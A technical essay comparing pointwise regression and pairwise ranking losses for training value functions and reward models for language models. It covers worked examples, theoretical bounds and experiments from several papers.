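A label that ranks two steps by their numerical values contains no information that the values lack. Ranking can still beat regression on such data because the loss determines which errors the network learns to avoid. Converting the values to a label changes them in two ways. Subtracting one value from the other removes whatever the prefix contributes to both, and keeping only the sign of the difference discards how much better one step did. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee and colleagues mainly study the first change, whereas critics of preference labels mostly object to the second.

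### Fitting values or differences

Lee and colleagues consider a dataset of $n$ prefixes with $k$ continuations each, which some policy has sampled, and a noisy numerical reward $r_{ij}$ for every continuation. Their first method, value regression (VR), fits a score $f$ to each reward by minimising

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\big(f(s_i,a_{ij})-r_{ij}\big)^2$$

Value difference regression (VDR) is the squared-difference loss from the section on the ranking loss, averaged over all pairs of continuations that share a prefix:

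$$\frac{1}{n\binom{k}{2}}\sum_i\sum_{j<l}\Big(\big[f(s_i,a_{ij})-f(s_i,a_{il})\big]-\big[r_{ij}-r_{il}\big]\Big)^2$$

We can compute VDR by taking the error of each score, subtracting the average error for that prefix, and squaring the result, without processing every pair. VDR is therefore ordinary regression in which every training prefix has its own free constant.

The main assumption concerns the two parts into which the team splits the reward:

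$$r^*(s,a)=f^*(s,a)+b^*(s)$$

The model must be able to represent $f^*$, but $b^*$ can be any function of the prefix. For a math problem, $b^*$ might reflect its difficulty. Lee and colleagues measure success by regret, the average reward lost by taking the highest-scoring continuation instead of the best one. There is one choice per prefix, so the theory doesn't cover a search that averages scores over later steps.

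### A case where regression picks the wrong step

One of the paper's proofs uses an example that is easy to restate with success rates. Half the problems are easy and half are hard, and at each one the policy either checks its work or skips the check. On easy problems, it succeeds 87.5% of the time after checking and 75% after skipping. On hard problems, the rates are 12.5% and 0%. Checking is better by 12.5 points on both, but the policy checks on only a quarter of the easy problems and on three quarters of the hard ones. The average rewards in the data are then

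$$\text{checking: } \tfrac14(0.875)+\tfrac34(0.125)=0.3125, \qquad \text{skipping: } \tfrac34(0.75)+\tfrac14(0)=0.5625$$

Skipping looks better because it mostly happens on easy problems, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose the value function can't represent difficulty and must use either these averages or the correct gap, with 0.125 for checking and 0 for skipping. The mean squared error is 0.11 for the averages and 0.28 for the correct gap, so VR selects the averages, which rank skipping above checking, and more data makes this mistake more certain.

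The difference between checking and skipping on the same problem is always 0.125. VDR therefore finds the correct scores as soon as one problem in the data has both kinds of step. With two continuations per problem, the chance that none of the first ten problems has both is under 1%.

Regression fails in this way only if problems vary in difficulty, the policy's behaviour varies with difficulty, and the value function cannot represent difficulty. A language model receives the problem as input and can probably represent much of its difficulty, so regression should usually fail less badly than this. Lee and colleagues leave open how well their assumption describes language models.

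### Cases where pairing only loses information

Now suppose that all problems are equally hard, a careful step earns 0.6 on average and a hasty one 0.4, and each reward has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The data contain two continuations for each of 100 prefixes. The policy nearly always samples the same kind of step twice for a prefix, so 48 prefixes have two careful steps, 48 have two hasty steps and four have one of each.

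VR compares the average of 100 careful steps with the average of 100 hasty ones, so its estimate of the gap has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{2/100}\approx 0.07$. VDR can estimate the gap only from mixed pairs, and there are four of these, so its standard error is $0.5\sqrt{2/4}\approx 0.35$. As a result, VR gets the order wrong 0.2% of the time and VDR 29% of the time.

Keeping only the order can lose more still. Suppose a shortcut raises the success rate from 80% to 85% at nine prefixes in ten and lowers it from 90% to 0% at the tenth, and the value function can't tell these prefixes apart. VDR gives the shortcut a relative score of

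$$0.9\times 0.05-0.1\times 0.9=-0.045$$

and so rejects it. With correct labels, the shortcut wins nine comparisons in ten, and the logistic loss puts it ahead by $\log 9\approx 2.2$. A policy that follows this ranking makes the right choice at 90% of prefixes, but its success rate is 4.5 points lower than if it never took the shortcut.

### What the theorems add

The first theorem covers a value function chosen from a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidates. It bounds the squared error of the centred scores, meaning the scores after subtracting each prefix's average. With constant factors omitted, apart from the 2, the bounds are

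$$\text{VR: } 2\varepsilon+\left(\frac{F^2+FR}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nk}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}, \qquad \text{VDR: } \left(\frac{F^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2+FR}{nk}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

Each bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $F$ is the largest score any candidate can give, $R$ is the largest reward, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest mean squared error any candidate can achieve on the actual rewards. $\varepsilon$ can be large even if one candidate ranks everything perfectly, because it includes the prefix's contribution.

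More data never removes $\varepsilon$ from the VR bound. The term $FR$ also shrinks faster in the VDR bound. Continuations of the same prefix share $b^*$, so sampling more of them doesn't average $b^*$ out, but taking differences removes it. Both bounds keep a term that depends only on $n$, because sampling more continuations of the training prefixes doesn't establish how well the model will do on new prefixes.

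These bounds are upper limits, so a larger bound for VR doesn't prove that its error is larger. The checking example does show a difference in one specific case, where VR keeps losing an eighth of the maximum reward and VDR eventually loses nothing.

A small centred error also doesn't guarantee good choices at rare continuations. If the bound on the error is $\gamma^2$, the regret is at most

$$2\gamma\sqrt{C-1}$$

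where $C$ grows as the candidates for first place become rarer in the data. If the rarest one has a probability of 1% at every prefix, $C$ is 100 and the bound is about 20 times $\gamma$.

For linear value functions, which add up weighted features of the text, neither method is always better. When regression can represent the true rewards, the bounds for $N=nk$ observations are roughly

$$\text{VR: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{VDR: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}$$

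Here $d$ is the number of features, and $d_C$ is the number of directions in which continuations of the same prefix differ. The constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_C$ measure how extreme the rarest examples are compared with typical ones. If the policy takes one of two steps only 1% of the time, $\alpha_C$ can be 7.1 while $\alpha_0$ is 2.0, because nearly all differences are zero. If a feature appears at only 1% of prefixes and is the same for all their continuations, $\alpha_0$ can be 7.1 while $\alpha_C$ is 1.4, because that feature cancels when continuations are compared. When regression can't represent the rewards, its bound gains $\varepsilon$ and several related terms, but the VDR bound doesn't change.

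Differencing removes only errors that are equal for all continuations of a prefix. Lee and colleagues also prove that without this restriction, every learning method has some reward function on which its expected regret is at least proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. VDR keeps the size of each gap, so these results do not directly cover the logistic or margin losses, which Lee and colleagues leave for future work.

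### Experiments on the same rewards

Lee and colleagues used a simulation with 200 prefixes and eight continuations per prefix to measure how much each weakness matters. They varied how often the policy tried the less common of two kinds of action and how much the prefix alone contributed to the reward. They tested eight versions of the problem, with 20 training sets for each. True values had a typical size of 1.

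When the policy tried the unusual kind 2% of the time and the prefix contributed nothing, VR's regret was lower by 0.004. As the prefix's contribution grew, VDR's regret became lower than VR's, by 0.019 at a medium setting and 0.25 at the highest. Pairing could therefore reduce regret far more than it increased it, as long as the data contained a few useful comparisons. When the policy never tried the unusual kind, VR's regret was lower by 0.57 to 0.84.

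Because a developer may not know which situation applies, the team mixed the two losses and chose the mixture with the lowest error on differences at held-out prefixes. The chosen mixture performed nearly as well as the better method whenever the data contained both kinds of action, but not when one kind was missing, because the held-out data lacked the same comparisons as the training data.

A second experiment used 1,000 prompts, each with 1,000 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Three existing reward models scored the answers. The team trained linear scorers on the Llama model's internal representations using 800 of the prompts, then used them to choose among the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200. Over five random splits, VDR had clearly lower regret with all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512, its regret was lower by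 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The choice of loss therefore depended on how many answers to each prompt had scores. The test used finished answers, not prefixes, and a linear scorer on frozen representations is less able to capture a prompt's difficulty than a fully trained network, which probably favours VDR.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that, on two datasets of chat answers, comparisons between answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The improvement was largest when answers to the same prompt were too similar. On these datasets, classifiers that judge each answer separately generally did better than Bradley-Terry models.

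The experiment closest to a value discrimination loss uses tree search for mathematics. Lee and colleagues took 800 problems from the AMC 12, an American school competition, and 200 from the harder AIME, and obtained Q-values from eight rollouts per problem. They trained two heads on the same candidate steps, on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned the Q-values by regression, and the other learned from pairs of the kind used in rStar-Math, with the logistic loss. Each head then guided a small search on 100 test problems. With linear heads, the search solved 16 problems using the ranking head and 15 using the regression head. With heads that had one hidden layer, it solved 13 and 10 respectively. Each result comes from a single search run, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

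### Keeping the size of the gap

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, argue that preference labels lose useful information, because they only show which of two steps is better and not where each step falls on a continuous scale. Their method, DVO, trains the policy directly on step values from tree search. (It is unrelated to DVPO.) It minimises

$$\frac12\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\big[\hat V(s+a)+r-\hat V(s)\big]\right)^2$$

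where $\hat V$ is the search's estimate and $r$ the reward for the step. The expression in square brackets is the step's advantage. DVO therefore removes the value of the prefix before fitting anything, much as VDR does. Its results are an argument for keeping the size of differences, not against taking differences.

If the reference policy takes steps A and B equally often, and their values are 0.8 and 0.3, the regression targets are +0.25 and −0.25. To match them with $\beta=0.1$, the policy would have to multiply A's probability by about 12 and divide B's by about 12. A starts at 50%, so its probability can't increase that much, and the best compromise, with equal weight on both steps, gives A about 96%. DPO with a label that always prefers A would keep pushing A's probability towards 100%, even if A were only slightly better.

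Zhang and colleagues trained three models for three rounds, with 10,000 problems per round and up to 80 search iterations per problem. The table compares DVO with DPO on pairs of steps.

| Model | GSM8K, step DPO | GSM8K, DVO | MATH, step DPO | MATH, DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 82.0% | 85.2% | 45.7% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 23.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 90.7% | 36.7% | 40.3% |

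DVO was also ahead by 3.0 to 4.4 points on AGIEval-Math, which the team didn't use for training. The two methods were close on four commonsense reasoning tests, with DVO ahead on three and step DPO on one.

The gains in mathematics are consistent, but the methods differ in more than the size of the gap. They shared search trees only in the first round, and they selected different examples from those trees. DVO also gives each step its own target, whereas DPO constrains only the gap between two steps. Zhang and colleagues observed that the log-ratios of correct solutions fell during DPO training and rose during DVO training. This difference could explain much of the benefit.

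DVO still beat DPO when both treated the whole solution as one step, which also supports that explanation. If a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the gap is always 1, so a preference label loses no information about its size. DVO's advantage must come from something else, perhaps its separate targets or information about how hard each question is. Comparing DPO with REBEL, which fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards, would have been more informative, but the team didn't include REBEL.

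DVO also depends on accurate search values. Its accuracy fell noticeably when the search ran for too few iterations, and more than 40 iterations generally gave better results. Guan and colleagues chose preference pairs for rStar-Math because they considered search values too imprecise to fit exactly.

### Separate ratings and preferences from people

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compares Bradley-Terry and regression reward models on the same prompts and answers, using scores and preferences that human raters gave separately, with neither computed from the other. Raters first scored two answers on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Removing unclear cases left 7,118 preference pairs. The models score whole answers, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about values of unfinished text.

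All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, regression on the helpfulness rating scored 93.0 and plain Bradley-Terry 91.5. Using the strength of preference as a margin inside the loss also gave 91.5. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the loss by the strength $m$, from 1 to 3:

$$-m\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Including the size of the preference in the loss raised the score to 92.7, nearly level with regression. This removed most of plain ranking's deficit, which fits Zhang and colleagues' argument. Results varied by category, though, and plain Bradley-Terry outscored regression on reasoning tasks, 97.9 to 95.8.

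These differences are small, and the team used RewardBench itself to select the best saved version of each model. Regression also used more compute, taking 24 node-hours and two passes over its data. Bradley-Terry took 8 node-hours and one pass, because a second pass caused overfitting.

Training first by regression on the ratings and then with the strength-weighted ranking loss on the collected preferences gave the best score, 93.7. When the team replaced the collected preferences with pairs computed from the ratings, the second stage didn't help, and the score was 92.9. The collected preferences evidently contained information that the ratings lacked. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time. A pair label can thus provide more information than two numerical targets when a person compares the answers directly and the rating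 scale is too coarse to record the difference.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained policies by DPO. The policy trained on collected preferences scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, and the one trained on converted ratings scored 47.7. Both scored below the original model's 55.7, although training on the collected preferences improved the model's results on two other chat tests.

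### The comparisons side by side

The table collects these comparisons and those from earlier sections. "Unclear" means that the training compute for the two versions is not established.

| Comparison | Same data? | Same training compute? | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdani and colleagues: ranking or regression head in MASPRM | Same searches, different examples | Unclear | Ranking, in 8 of 8 |
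| Li and Li: PQM or squared error on step labels | Yes | Unclear | Ranking, in 6 of 6 |
| *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*: PQM's loss or cross-entropy | Yes | Unclear | Ranking on two benchmarks, cross-entropy on MATH500 |
| Chen and colleagues: SVPO with both value losses or one | Same searches | Unclear | Both losses |
| SKROP: regression with or without a margin loss | Yes | Unclear | No clear difference |
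| Guan and colleagues: ranking or regression on rStar-Math's Q-values | Same round of searches | Unclear | Ranking, in 7 of 7, by small amounts |
| Huang and colleagues: DVPO with ratings or pair labels, both by regression | Same dataset | Unclear | Comparable |
| Kang and Oh: PVO's reward differences or temporal-difference learning | Yes | Same networks and settings | Differences, on average |
| Lee and colleagues: VDR or VR for choosing answers | Yes | Very little for either | VDR, with 64 or more answers per prompt |
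| Lee and colleagues: ranking or regression for tree search | Yes | Small heads only | Ranking, by 1 and 3 problems in 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues: DVO or step DPO | Same searches in the first round | Same number of steps | Regression, in 12 of 13 |
| Wang and colleagues: strength-weighted ranking or regression | Same prompts and answers | No, 8 or 24 node-hours | Nearly level |

Ranking beats regression in most comparisons where a value function chooses between reasoning steps. However, building pairs usually involves selecting clearly good and clearly bad steps, so some of the advantage may come from that selection. Lee and colleagues' tree-search experiment controls for this by using the same steps for both losses, but it is too small to show whether any advantage remains.

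### Ranking accuracy, calibration and policy quality

A loss can produce good ranking accuracy (the share of pairs a model orders correctly) but poor calibration (how well its scores match actual outcomes), or the reverse. For example, if a policy takes steps A and B equally often, and their success rates differ but average 55%, a value function that scores both at 0.55 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank one above the other. Scores on an arbitrary scale can order every pair correctly but don't estimate the probability of success.

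Wang and colleagues' reward models show the same contrast. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, and each level has a meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in its pair. A developer can use the regression model to discard every answer below a fixed quality, but can use the Bradley-Terry model only to compare answers to the same prompt.

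Better ranking doesn't always produce a better policy either. Ranking accuracy counts every pair equally, but the harm from a wrong choice depends on how far apart the two options are in value, as the shortcut example showed. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning rewards for Atari games, neither preferences nor regression consistently led to better play.

Wang and colleagues ran PPO with an older regression reward model and with their best Bradley-Terry model, and the resulting policies scored 49.3 and 58.6 on Arena-Hard. The loss may not explain this gap, because the reward models also had different base models and training data, and the paper doesn't compare policies trained with matched reward models. Switching from PPO to REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without a learned critic, made a much larger difference, raising the score from 58.6 to 85.0 with the same Bradley-Terry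 model.
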